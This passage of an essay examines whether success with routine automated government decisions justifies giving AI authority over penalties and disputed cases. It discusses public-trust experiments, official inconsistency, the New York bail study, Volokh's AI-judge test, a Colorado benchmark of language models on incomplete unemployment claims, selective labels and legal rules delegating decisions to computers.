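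A rough calculation from the paper's totals and statistical appendix suggests this explains most of the drop. The share answering "just right" seems to have risen from about 37% to about 50%. But the share wanting less AI also seems to have risen, from about one in six to about one in four, so even a very positive description may have put some people off.

The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of people in the human version who felt a lack of control, so one of the two figures may be an error. The appendix implies that about 45% wanted more AI after reading the human text on tax, 55% after the one on welfare and 32% after the one on bail. These average close to 45%, so the figure is probably right for the question about AI. Its match with the figure for lack of control may be a coincidence.

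Many people who liked the routine system seem to have thought it was enough, so the drop from 45.4% to 23% doesn't show that successful automation turns the public against AI. But the drop is a problem for a government that expects each success to win support for the next step.

### "Failure by success"

Wuttke and colleagues worry about a longer process, which they call "failure by success". They draw on principal-agent theory, which studies cases where one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully observe. In a standard example, a client wants a lawyer who knows more than she does, but that makes the lawyer's work hard for her to judge. Wuttke and colleagues argue that a government faces a similar problem when it hands work to AI, and that citizens face it too, since the government is supposed to act for them.

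In one possible scenario, an agency automates simple decisions, payments arrive sooner, and trust in the government rises. This success makes further automation look safe, so the agency automates more and keeps fewer experienced staff. Some years later, its officials can no longer check the software's results or go back to the old way of working, and people who object can't find anyone to hear them. Once the public notices, trust falls below where it began.

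This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys from a system's first years. However, the experiment tested only the last step in the process, whether people react badly when they learn of such problems. Respondents read about the benefits and the harm within a few minutes of each other. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not survey people in the future and used the texts as an approximation. They have not shown that early success leads agencies to neglect appeals or lose expertise, or that the public would notice if it did.

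An agency could also avoid the process by automating easy approvals while keeping enough trained staff, publishing its rules and hearing appeals properly. None of the three problem texts would describe such an agency. However, agencies under pressure to save money might not do this.

### Reactions to higher stakes

People are generally more wary of automation when a decision can hurt someone. Before an experiment on Mechanical Turk began, most participants opposed replacing officials with algorithms, especially when the decision involved a sanction. They were more open to algorithms that gave out help, particularly when the decision concerned a whole group or area.

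The British experiment had more mixed results. People who read about human officials were less likely to want more AI when the topic was bail than when it was tax or welfare. But the favourable text raised trust in government by about as much for bail (0.38 points) as for tax (0.41). One reason may be that the bail software only gave a risk score as an initial assessment, whereas the AI in the welfare text processed every application and often approved simple ones within a day. The experiment therefore didn't test how people would react to software that keeps someone in jail without a human decision.

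How legitimate people consider a decision seems to depend heavily on how much authority the software has. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people about three ways to set the European Union's annual budget. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. When politicians chose among the AI's suggestions, respondents rated the process and its results as highly as those of the existing system, although they thought the existing system more democratic. A budget is a political choice, not an administrative decision about one person, so this is only indirect evidence about penalties. But it fits Longoni and colleagues' finding about a person having the final say.

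People's reasons for supporting or opposing AI may also depend on the level of decision. A German survey, reported in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found that people more committed to liberal democracy were less supportive of AI, but only in high-level politics. If attitudes to routine and weightier decisions have different sources, winning support for AI in routine decisions may do little to increase support for it in weightier ones.

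Few studies so far have varied both the stakes of a decision and the software's role in it. Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) note in *Balancing Automation and Discretion* that earlier researchers mostly examined the two separately. Their own experiment used a simulated self-service kiosk and had 43 participants.

### Carry-over has been inferred, not measured

These comparisons suggest that people like automated penalties less than automated permits, but they don't show that trust fails to carry over. Nora might strongly oppose automated penalties and still oppose them less than she would have if her allowance had arrived late.

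To measure carry-over, researchers would have to test whether experience with a routine system changes what the same people think of a weightier one. No published study appears to have done this with permits or benefits as the routine system and sanctions as the weightier one. The Mechanical Turk experiment followed the same people, but only for 7 to 10 days, and their experience was with an employer. Claims that successful permit systems will or won't make the public accept automated penalties are therefore inferences from studies of other things.

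A government could run a much better test by introducing automatic approval of housing allowances in randomly chosen regions a year before the others. Researchers could survey the same claimants before the change, a year later, and again after the agency announced automated penalties. If trust carries over, people in the early regions should object less to the penalties. The surveys would need to ask about the four attitudes separately and include people whom the software had refused or left waiting. Researchers could later check what people did when they received a penalty, since someone who says she accepts automated penalties may still appeal against her own.

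A cruder test may already be possible with the British data, which Wuttke and colleagues have made public. The topics came in random order, so some respondents read about successful tax software just before they read about bail, while others had just read about human tax officials. If the first group was more comfortable with AI in bail decisions, that would be a small sign of carry-over. The paper does not report this comparison. Even a clear result would only show the effect of a few minutes of reading, and people may react differently after years of dealing with a real agency.

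## The argument that accurate systems deserve wider authority

People may dislike a way of making decisions that would serve them better. Nora could hate the idea of automated penalties and still get fairer treatment from software than from the official who now handles her file. Several legal scholars think something like this is true of many government decisions, or soon will be. In its simplest form, the argument is:

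1. Officials make many mistakes, and they disagree with each other about similar cases.
2. On the decisions it already makes, the software makes fewer mistakes.
3. What matters most to the people affected is whether the decision is right.
4. The software should therefore get authority over more kinds of decision as its record grows.

The scholars who come closest to defending this all add conditions to it, and the conditions turn out to matter a good deal.

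### Officials who disagree

The claim that officials decide inconsistently is the easiest part of the argument to support. People who are refused disability benefits by the US Social Security Administration can eventually take their case to one of its judges. A 2011 study of the fifteen busiest judges in one office found that their grant rates ranged from less than 10% to more than 90%. Research by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, discussed in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, found that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of getting asylum from one judge and a 5% chance from another. Both studies are well over a decade old, so current rates may differ.

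Many courts and agencies assign cases by lottery, which should give each judge a similar mix over time, so differences in the strength of cases probably don't explain why some judges are stricter than others. For a claimant whose case could go either way, a random draw between a strict judge and a lenient one has much the same effect as a coin toss, yet an appeal court would throw out a ruling that a judge had reached by tossing a coin.

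Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation "noise", which they define as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical" (quoted in Kling, *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*). Bias, by contrast, is error in a consistent direction. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors by eliminating noise.

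Suppose the right cut to Nora's allowance is 100 a month. Half of the officials would cut it by 50 and the other half by 150. Their average is right, but each of them is wrong by 50. Software that always cuts 120 has a bias of 20 and no noise. Mean squared error, a standard measure, adds the square of the bias to the square of the noise. The officials score 0² + 50² = 2,500 and the software scores 20² + 0² = 400, so the software does much better even though only the software is biased on average. If it always cut 170, it would score 4,900 and do worse than the officials. Removing noise reduces error only if the remaining bias is small enough. Sunstein acknowledges the related danger that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination when its data, or the outcome it predicts, already reflect it.

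The example also assumes that there is one right cut. If the law lets the agency reduce an allowance "where reasonable", one official might cut it by a third and another by half without either making a legal mistake. It still seems unfair if two claimants in the same position get different amounts, but the agency could reduce that unfairness by publishing a guideline for its officials. Someone would have to choose the standard amount, and although software can apply it evenly, the software's accuracy is no guide to what the amount should be.

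Sunstein's claim also fits some kinds of software better than others. Fixed rules and trained scoring models return the same result for the same data. A language model, the most likely candidate for discretionary cases, can give different answers to the same question on different runs, or to two claimants who describe the same facts in different words.

Officials also make plain mistakes. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly half of the 2022 denials in SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, were either incorrect or made without proper notice. That figure includes correct denials with defective notices, so the share of people wrongly denied was probably lower. Officials can also be slow. States paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and less than 60% when applications surged. Software should therefore be compared with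 officials as they actually work, with backlogs and old computers, rather than with an ideal official.

### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that software could make a weightier decision better than officials do comes from bail hearings in New York City, where a judge decides whether an arrested person awaits trial at home or in jail. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of a machine-learning model that predicted which defendants would fail to return to court (the study calls this "crime" for short). New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

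The researchers asked what would have happened if the city had jailed people in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, "crime" would have fallen by between 14.4% and 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed between 18.5% and 41.9% fewer people without an increase in "crime".

The ranges are wide because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The lower figures assume that all of them would have failed to return. To narrow the ranges, the researchers used the fact that strict and lenient judges got similar defendants by chance. When a lenient judge released someone whom a strict judge would probably have jailed, the researchers could see what that person did.

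*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports that the additional people jailed by strict judges were not simply the next-riskiest after those jailed by lenient judges. If they had been, the strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in "crime" while jailing only 48.2% as many people. The article attributes the model's advantage over the judges to less bias and no noise. It calls the judges' main bias "Current Offense Bias", which is giving too much weight to the current charge and too little to the rest of the defendant's record.

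A judge might have had good reasons that the prediction left out. If she released a mother because jail would have cost the children their home, and the mother then missed a hearing, the study would count the release against the judge. Later work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan partly deals with this problem. He analysed 758,027 New York decisions and found that, for at least 32% of judges, no consistent set of priorities combined with sound predictions could explain their choices. But Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* reports that he also found that replacing judges with an algorithm would not necessarily improve outcomes.

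The University of Chicago Crime Lab built an algorithm to advise New York judges on pretrial release, with support from the Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation (Ludwig and Mullainathan 2021, acknowledgements). Judges were free to ignore its advice. In January 2020, a state reform required the release without bail of most people arrested for nonviolent offences, whatever their predicted risk. A student magazine, Yale Scientific, described risk assessment as "essentially obsolete" for these cases. Lawmakers have since narrowed the reform several times. But for the people the reform covered, it no longer mattered whether the judge or the model predicted better, because the legislature had decided that predicted risk did not justify jailing them.

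### Judging software by its results

The legal case for algorithmic decisions owes a lot to Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017), which recommends "measured optimism". They use "adjudicating" in the broad American sense. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, argues that existing US law does not bar such decisions, because an algorithm has no private interests to pursue and officials have to give it a precisely stated goal, which they can disclose. It also argues that accurate and cheap software should do well on the usual American test for due process, which partly concerns error rates and costs.

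Coglianese and Lehr compare machine learning to the machines that governments already use to weigh and measure things. A food inspector who fines a shop for storing milk at 12 degrees only has to show that her thermometer gives correct readings, not explain the physics behind it.

People can check a thermometer against a better one, but an agency that wants to know whether its software is right that a sister's help counts as "regular support" usually has to ask people, and people disagree. Suppose two judges see similar cases, and one grants 10% while the other grants 90%. They would have to disagree on at least 80% of cases, and in each of those the software can match only one of them, so its average rate of agreement with the two judges can't exceed 60%. The evidence that officials are inconsistent therefore also makes it harder to show that software is accurate, at least if "accurate"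 means agreeing with officials.

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would judge a machine entirely by the quality of its output, without asking how it "thinks". In his proposed test, a program and, say, ten ordinary judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experienced retired judges, who don't know which opinions came from the program, would say which ones persuade them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. Volokh doesn't require perfection, because the people the program would replace also make mistakes.

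This was a thought experiment in 2019, but language models can now write long legal arguments, so someone could run the test. Volokh's program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome, then choose the outcome whose opinion was most persuasive. He thinks persuasion is a fair standard because a panel that is really persuaded by an opinion believes the result is legally correct. He suggests it would be odd to call a judge bad at judging if she keeps convincing you she is right.

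This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that the program doesn't "understand" law. It is weaker against the worry that the program might win by writing better, because a panel could prefer a well-argued opinion for the wrong side to a clumsy one for the right side. One check would be to have the program also write its best opinion for the opposite result and see which the panel prefers. Volokh acknowledges that questions of fact would need a different test, since a persuasive account of whether Nora's sister made a gift or a loan can still be false. He suggests using cases where the organisers know the truth from evidence that the contestants don't see.

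Ten cases would also be far too few, although Volokh offers the number only as an illustration. A program that makes no serious mistakes in ten cases could still make them in as many as a quarter or so of all cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the panel would need to see roughly 3,000 cases without a serious mistake.

### Correcting every later case

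Software may also be easier to correct than officials, even if it isn't more accurate at the start. When a court overturns one official's decision, thousands of other officials may carry on as before, and even that official may not change her habits. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that if a court orders an agency to improve an algorithm, the improvement reaches every case the system handles from then on. One successful appeal could therefore help people who would never have appealed.

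For the same reason, an undetected error reaches every case it applies to. If a system decides 100,000 cases a year and misreads a rule that affects 1% of them, it will have wronged 2,000 people by the time a court notices two years later. Correcting the code doesn't compensate them. Caputo warns that setting aside all of a system's past decisions could leave millions of people in limbo, and he thinks courts may often do better to let those decisions stand while the agency fixes the flaw. Correction is simpler with fixed rules than with machine learning. Developers can rewrite one faulty rule, but if they retrain a model to treat one group properly, its decisions about other people may change.

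Caputo therefore wants agencies to keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, test results, known weaknesses and history of changes. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put the system through proper audits, though a challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw. A good record would earn legal weight only if someone outside the agency had checked it. Caputo says his scheme would fail, adding only another layer of paperwork, if the cost of auditing rose as fast as the complexity of the systems.

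He is most hopeful about using AI for high-volume decisions with little discretion, such as permits and benefits. He also thinks it can help in technical rule-making, mainly by making the evidence easier to examine. He would not let it decide questions that depend on values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, because technical skill can't make up for the lack of a democratic mandate.

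It isn't always obvious which decisions involve little discretion. Caputo includes disability claims because officials match a person's condition to a statutory definition. Yet the fifteen judges who ranged from under 10% to over 90% were deciding disability claims. Some of them may have been very bad at applying a clear definition. The definition may also leave much more to judgement than it seems to, at least in the disputed cases that reach a judge. If so, an agency that wants to automate disability appeals can't cite the judges' disagreement as proof of their incompetence and also call the task routine.

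### From "accurate here" to "entitled there"

When an agency argues that its software should decide penalties because the software grants allowances accurately, the agency moves from one task to another and from a claim about performance to a claim about who should decide.

People often make the first kind of jump about each other. Law firms promote associates who write good drafts, and Volokh would promote AI in the same way, from drafting opinions for a judge to deciding cases itself. This works with people partly because their abilities tend to go together. A lawyer who reads contracts carefully will probably read statutes carefully. But the program that compares Nora's income with a ceiling and the language model that reads her letter about her sister may have nothing in common except the agency that runs them. If so, the first program's ten-year record isn't evidence about the second.

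Volokh's own proposal avoids this mistake, because the panel tests the program on the work it would do as a judge. Coglianese and Lai's *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) also recommends that officials proceed case by case. Their *Assessing Automated Administration* advises agencies to ask whether each proposed use meets the preconditions for AI and is likely to outperform the existing process. On their view, success with permits would at most justify testing the system on penalties.

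Even if the software passes such a trial, it doesn't follow that it has authority. Nora's neighbour, a retired benefits lawyer, might work out her allowance more accurately than the agency does, but nobody has to pay Nora what the neighbour says. A judge who gets the law wrong still binds both sides until a higher court overturns her ruling. Legal systems separate being right from having the authority to decide because people disagree about what is right, and somebody's answer has to stand in the meantime. Volokh accepts this. He thinks most American courts would need constitutional amendments before they could have AI judges, and that so large a change should have more than ordinary majority support.

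In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations in legal texts, and so would lack the kind of reasons that a valid judicial decision needs. Volokh would answer that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness either, and that they write their explanations after deciding.

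Accuracy still bears on who should get authority. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, observe that legislatures give agencies enormous power largely because of their expertise. They see automation as a threat to that justification, but the same justification can also support automation. If agencies decide instead of courts because they are more expert, and software turns out to be more expert still, a legislature has a reason, sometimes a strong one, to let the software decide. If officials wrongly refuse 100 people in every 1,000 and software would wrongly refuse 40, keeping the officials deprives 60 more people of something they were owed, and anyone who defends keeping them should be able to say what those people get in return.

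How strongly accuracy supports giving software wider authority depends on which errors the software avoids. Suppose officials who review 1,000 suspected overpayments penalise 40 honest claimants and miss 60 dishonest ones, while software reviewing the same cases penalises 50 honest claimants and misses 10 dishonest ones. The software makes 60 errors to the officials' 100, but it penalises ten more honest people. An honest claimant would therefore prefer the officials, even though the treasury would prefer the software. Claimants may also care about things that no error count includes, such as whether anyone listened to them.

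### Authority granted once or in stages

Volokh thinks one overall evaluation of an AI system could replace many small ones, as when a law firm makes an associate a partner and mostly stops checking her drafts. This is reasonable with people because they change slowly, but a supplier can replace the model behind a government system over a weekend, and the old model's results may then be a poor guide to how the new one performs. Caputo would require an agency to give notice and update its documentation whenever a change to a system significantly affected its outcomes, reasoning or treatment of particular groups. A stricter rule would tie the system's authority to the version that passed the evaluation, so that a major update had to pass again before it could decide anything.

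An agency could also hand over authority in stages. For a year, the software might propose a decision on every penalty while officials decided the same cases without seeing the proposals. If an independent panel found the proposals at least as good as the officials' decisions, the software could decide small penalties that are easy to refund, and later larger ones. Martin and colleagues recommend similar pilots. They would also have officials regularly re-examine a random sample of the software's output, which catches errors and keeps the officials in practice. The more a system decides by itself, the more scrutiny they would apply. Volokh also expects a long trial period, and suggests that businesses try AI arbitration first. But those businesses would have agreed to it, and Nora can't take her housing allowance to another agency.

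Each stage can test the software on the job it would do next, which a record of routine approvals doesn't do. Some problems would still appear only later. During the trial year, claimants have no reason to learn which phrases the software responds to, and experienced officials are still there to handle its errors. Once the software makes the decisions, claimants start to adapt, and the agency may lose the staff it would need to take the job back, as in "failure by success". To guard against this, the agency would have to decide before the trial what error rate would end it, and keep paying people who could take over.

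## Whether accuracy on routine cases carries over to disputed ones

An agency's reported accuracy of 97% is an average over the cases its software decided. If the software handles simple cases well and difficult ones badly, that average depends heavily on how many of the cases were difficult. Routine systems pass most difficult cases to officials, but a tribunal gets many of them because most claimants with complete and undisputed facts have already received a decision.

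Cases are often difficult because a fact is missing. When Nora's agency first noticed the deposits, nobody there knew whether the money was a gift, a loan or wages, and the right next step was to ask her. If software has only decided complete files, nobody can tell from its record whether it would ask for a missing fact.

### Colorado's unfinished claims

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice that a decisive fact is missing in questions about unemployment insurance. In the United States, this insurance pays people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave the researchers the material it uses to teach officials when they know enough to decide, and they wrote 250 questions from it. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four critical facts, so the correct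 answer was "inconclusive".

One question concerns a worker who quit after the employer cut their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. It includes the employer's reason for the cut and the usual local pay for the job. It omits whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, which officials should also consider under Colorado's guidance.

Four AI systems received the same statutes and guidance along with a short prompt. Three of them were also tested with detailed instructions to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing facts whenever critical information was absent. The table shows the share of correct answers.

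| System | Complete cases, short prompt | Incomplete cases, short prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the short prompt, a program that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 56% overall, while the best of the four scored 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

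The short prompt probably caused some of this, because it asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that the facts might be insufficient. Still, a busy official using a chatbot will probably write something closer to the short prompt than to the detailed one.

### The same software with a different caseload

With the short prompt, the four systems averaged about 87% accuracy on complete cases and 15% on incomplete ones. If *m* is the share of incomplete cases in a caseload, their expected accuracy is (1 − *m*) × 87% + *m* × 15%.

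Real caseloads can include many incomplete cases. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight Colorado officials worked through old unemployment claims and wanted more facts in 87% of them.

| Caseload | Share incomplete | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine claims (hypothetical) | 10% | 80% |
| The 250 test questions | 56% | 47% |
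| Appeals (hypothetical) | 60% | 44% |
| Claims in the officials' trial | 87% | 24% |

An agency that measured 80% accuracy on routine claims and expected the same on appeals would overestimate its accuracy on appeals by 36 percentage points, even though the software was the same.

The 24% is a rough guess because the trial covered only people who had quit their jobs, and the researchers chose the sample partly by whether officials had originally asked for more facts. An undisputed layoff often needs no further questions, and officials sometimes ask about things that turn out not to matter.

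The formula holds only if the software does equally well on complete cases wherever they come from, which is doubtful. A complete file usually reaches a tribunal because somebody disputes what it means, so it is likely to be harder than one that software approved in seconds. Incomplete cases also vary in difficulty, because a file that lacks a single fact looks much like a complete one. GPT 5.2 recognised that facts were missing in 70% of the cases that lacked four, but in only 30% of incomplete cases overall.

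### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues also built SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), a method that makes a model look for gaps before it decides. SPEC first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance, then passes the case through three "agents", which are separate calls to a language model with different instructions.

The first agent turns the passages into a checklist without judging the case. For the worker with the pay cut, the list would include whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. The second agent checks each item against the stated facts. It quotes the words that satisfy the item or, if there are none, marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap could change the outcome. The third agent reviews this work and can overrule it. The system decides only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive"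 and lists what an official should find out.

SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases, so its expected accuracy is 89% for any mix of the two. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised only 8% of incomplete cases with the short prompt, so the model evidently could spot missing facts when made to look for them. Separating the three steps also helped, since a single agent that did all three recognised 75% of incomplete cases.

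Old fixed-rule programs could do something similar by stopping when a required number was missing. SPEC gives a language model similar fields to fill, but it depends on guidance detailed enough to supply them. If the law lets an agency cut an allowance "where reasonable" and gives no further criteria, the model will have few fields to fill.

The test was also tidier than a real dispute. The same team designed the method and wrote the questions, and it made cases incomplete by removing facts outright. Real files contain vague statements, and people may disagree about which facts matter. SPEC treats a statement as true unless another one contradicts it. If the claimant and the employer contradict each other on a decisive point, its output is a request for more fact-finding.

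That is sensible for an official at the start of a claim. But a tribunal that has already heard both sides often has nobody left to ask and must decide whom to believe. We can therefore infer little from SPEC's 89% about how well software would make that decision.

### Deciding too early and waiting too long

A system can avoid premature decisions by deferring more often, but then it may also defer on cases it could have decided. With the detailed instructions, GPT 5.2 tripled its score on incomplete cases but lost 17 points on complete ones. Afane and colleagues also added gap-finding instructions to Tree-of-Thoughts, a technique in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, and the combination got 96% of incomplete cases right but only 53% of complete ones. The detailed instructions improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both kinds of case, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Sonnet still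 missed more than half of the incomplete cases, however.

Software that decides only the easiest tenth of its cases can have a very low error rate, so an error rate means little without the system's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses both measures to describe systems that may decline to answer.

Someone also has to judge how much worse a wrong decision is than a needless delay. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) does this for legal research tools by multiplying the number of wrong citations by a factor *k* and adding the number of needless reviews. The same method can compare GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on 1,000 benefit claims, using their scores with detailed instructions. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that every mistake on a complete case is a needless delay.

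| System | 10% of claims incomplete | 60% of claims incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | 288 delays, 10 premature decisions | 128 delays, 60 premature decisions |
| Gemini 3 | 108 delays, 35 premature decisions | 48 delays, 210 premature decisions |

When few claims are incomplete, GPT 5.2 is the better choice only if a premature decision is more than about seven times as bad as a delay. When many are incomplete, it is the better choice even if a premature decision is only a little over half as bad as a delay. An agency that chose the best system for routine claims could therefore have chosen the worse one for appeals.

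Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research, and *k* would be no easier to estimate for benefits. A delay can be harmful. Magesh and colleagues note that fact-finding can take weeks, and a person who has just lost her job may have no other income.

A system that defers on Nora's claim could either ask her for a bank statement or hand her file to an official. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models a similar choice on 200 sets of medical evidence, and the models disagreed about which action to take on 137 of them. How often a claimant is asked for more documents may therefore depend on which model her agency bought.

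### Newer models

Demir tested models available in October 2026 on a related problem, using CaseHOLD, an existing test built from American court opinions. In each item, a model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and picks which of five statements gives that case's holding, the point of law it decided. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these".

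Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, an old model) of the altered items. The prompt can't explain much of this, since it listed "none" as an option. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was present.

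When Gemini's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed with it, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. No published study appears to have tested those models on the Colorado questions. They might well do much better, since a checklist helped an older model so much.

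However, an agency may not be able to use the strongest models. In the Colorado trial, claimants' data had to stay inside the department's own systems, so Magesh and colleagues used a small model that could run there. When an agency cites test results in support of wider automation, it matters whether those results come from the model it will use.

### Right once and right every time

In most tests, a model answers each question once or is scored on its average over several tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are right every time. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

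The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

A benefits system that scores 97% when tested once on each claim could be getting the same 3% of claims wrong on every run, in which case staff can look for the pattern and fix it. Or it could have a 3% chance of failing on any claim, so it might refuse a claimant on Monday whom it would have approved on Tuesday. The outcome would then depend partly on chance, as it does when cases are assigned to strict or lenient judges, though on a smaller scale. Disputes leave more room for this inconsistency because the two sides describe the same events in different words.

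Kelly and colleagues deliberately built their questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the models look worse. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved looking at images, so software might be more consistent than the models were on this test if it reads typed statements, though perhaps not if it reads scanned payslips. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" on the test in the six months before its release. An agency could run a similar test by submitting each of a few hundred old files several times, with the facts reworded, and counting how often the decision changed.

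### Disputes without an agreed answer

All these scores depend on someone knowing the right answer. Afane and colleagues knew it for their incomplete cases because they had removed the facts themselves. In Nora's appeal, judges could know every fact and still disagree about "regular support".

Researchers can test a model by treating the court's decision as the right answer. This works best where the law leaves little choice. If a judge imposed 12 months and a model proposed 14, this method counts the model as wrong, even if another judge would have imposed 14. On Chinese criminal cases in *ChJGBench* (2026), general-purpose models scored 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1 for the charge but only 0.48 to 0.61 for the fine. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap, with GPT-5.6 matching the court's exact charge in 89% of 128 criminal cases and its exact sentence in 85%.

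Evaluators can also compare software with the average answer of many people. Models can look poor on this measure unless individual people are measured the same way. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that three models' answers were about 20 to 24 percentage points away from the human average, about as far as a typical person's answer (21 to 23 points). That may be reassuring about the models, but a tribunal can't use it to determine which answer is legally correct.

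Magesh and colleagues built a tool that drafts the follow-up questions an official sends to a claimant or employer. They evaluated it with rankings, which don't require a right answer. Quality reviewers at the department compared sets of questions for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the questions officials had originally sent in 31%.

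The model seems to have done about as well as officials who had enough time. The reviewers preferred its questions to the original ones, but they also preferred the questions officials wrote during the trial, without AI and without a backlog, to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Ranking the questions also can't show whether any of them would have led to the right decision.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

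Sometimes a case has a right answer that the agency learns only if it decides the case a certain way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the New York bail study, nobody could observe whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out a similar problem in medicine. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, doctors can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

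*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) discusses child-protection hotlines, where staff find out whether a report of maltreatment was true only if they choose to investigate it. Suppose a hotline gets 1,000 reports, investigates 300 and confirms maltreatment in 120. Software that would have flagged 110 of those 120 seems to catch 92% of cases. But if 80 of the 700 uninvestigated reports were also true, and the software would have flagged only 20 of them, it would catch 130 of 200 cases, or 65%. The agency would still calculate 92% from its records.

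Training has the same problem as testing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records learns how likely maltreatment is only among the cases that a person already found suspicious. Likewise, a model trained on tribunal rulings learns who wins among people who appealed, and may be a poor guide to how many people who didn't appeal should have won.

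Differences between strict and lenient officials offer a partial remedy, as they did in the bail study. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. Comparing officials helps little with reports that every screener would dismiss, and it is harder when officials act on things the file doesn't record, such as a caller's frightened voice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats a similar case, in which a judge knows more than the algorithm. Without further assumptions, researchers can often give only a range for how well the algorithm would do in that case.

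A random audit also helps, but to find overpayments the software misses, Nora's agency would have to check some claimants it has no reason to suspect. Those checks intrude on people who have done nothing to prompt them, so the agency has good reason to keep the sample small. But if one in 200 of these claimants has undeclared income, a sample of 400 would include about two, far too few to estimate how many the software misses.

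## How the law comes to allow computers to exercise discretion

An agency needs legal authority to let software decide discretionary or disputed cases, but it doesn't need good test results. A legislature can grant that authority before anyone has built the software.

Statutes usually give powers to people. A minister "may" reduce an allowance, or must pay a claim once she "is satisfied" that it is genuine, and officials exercise these powers in her name. A computer isn't an official, so courts can doubt whether its output is a decision. In *Pintarich*, an Australian case from 2018, a tax official typed details into a program that produced a letter from a template. The letter appeared to tell a taxpayer that he could settle his debt, interest included, with a lump sum. After he paid it, the tax office asked for more interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided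 to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding.

### Making a computer's output count

Lawmakers can remove this doubt with a computer-delegation provision, which makes a program's output count as the decision of the official who holds the power. An early example is section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, which lets either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make the minister's benefit decisions.

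A provision like this can protect claimants. If one had applied to the computer-generated letter in *Pintarich*, the tax office would have found it harder to deny that the letter was a decision.

But section 2 covers "any decision", whether a program is adding up pension contributions or judging if a claimant had a good reason for leaving her job. An officer has to be responsible for the computer's operation, but can keep it running properly without ever considering a claimant's reasons. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that claimants could challenge fully automated decisions on this ground if officials barely oversee them. It says they might also argue that the department had "fettered" its discretion. Under an old rule of public law, an official with a discretion may follow a policy but must stay willing to depart from it in an unusual case, which a program with fixed rules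 can't do. Counsel does not report that any claimant has won with either argument.

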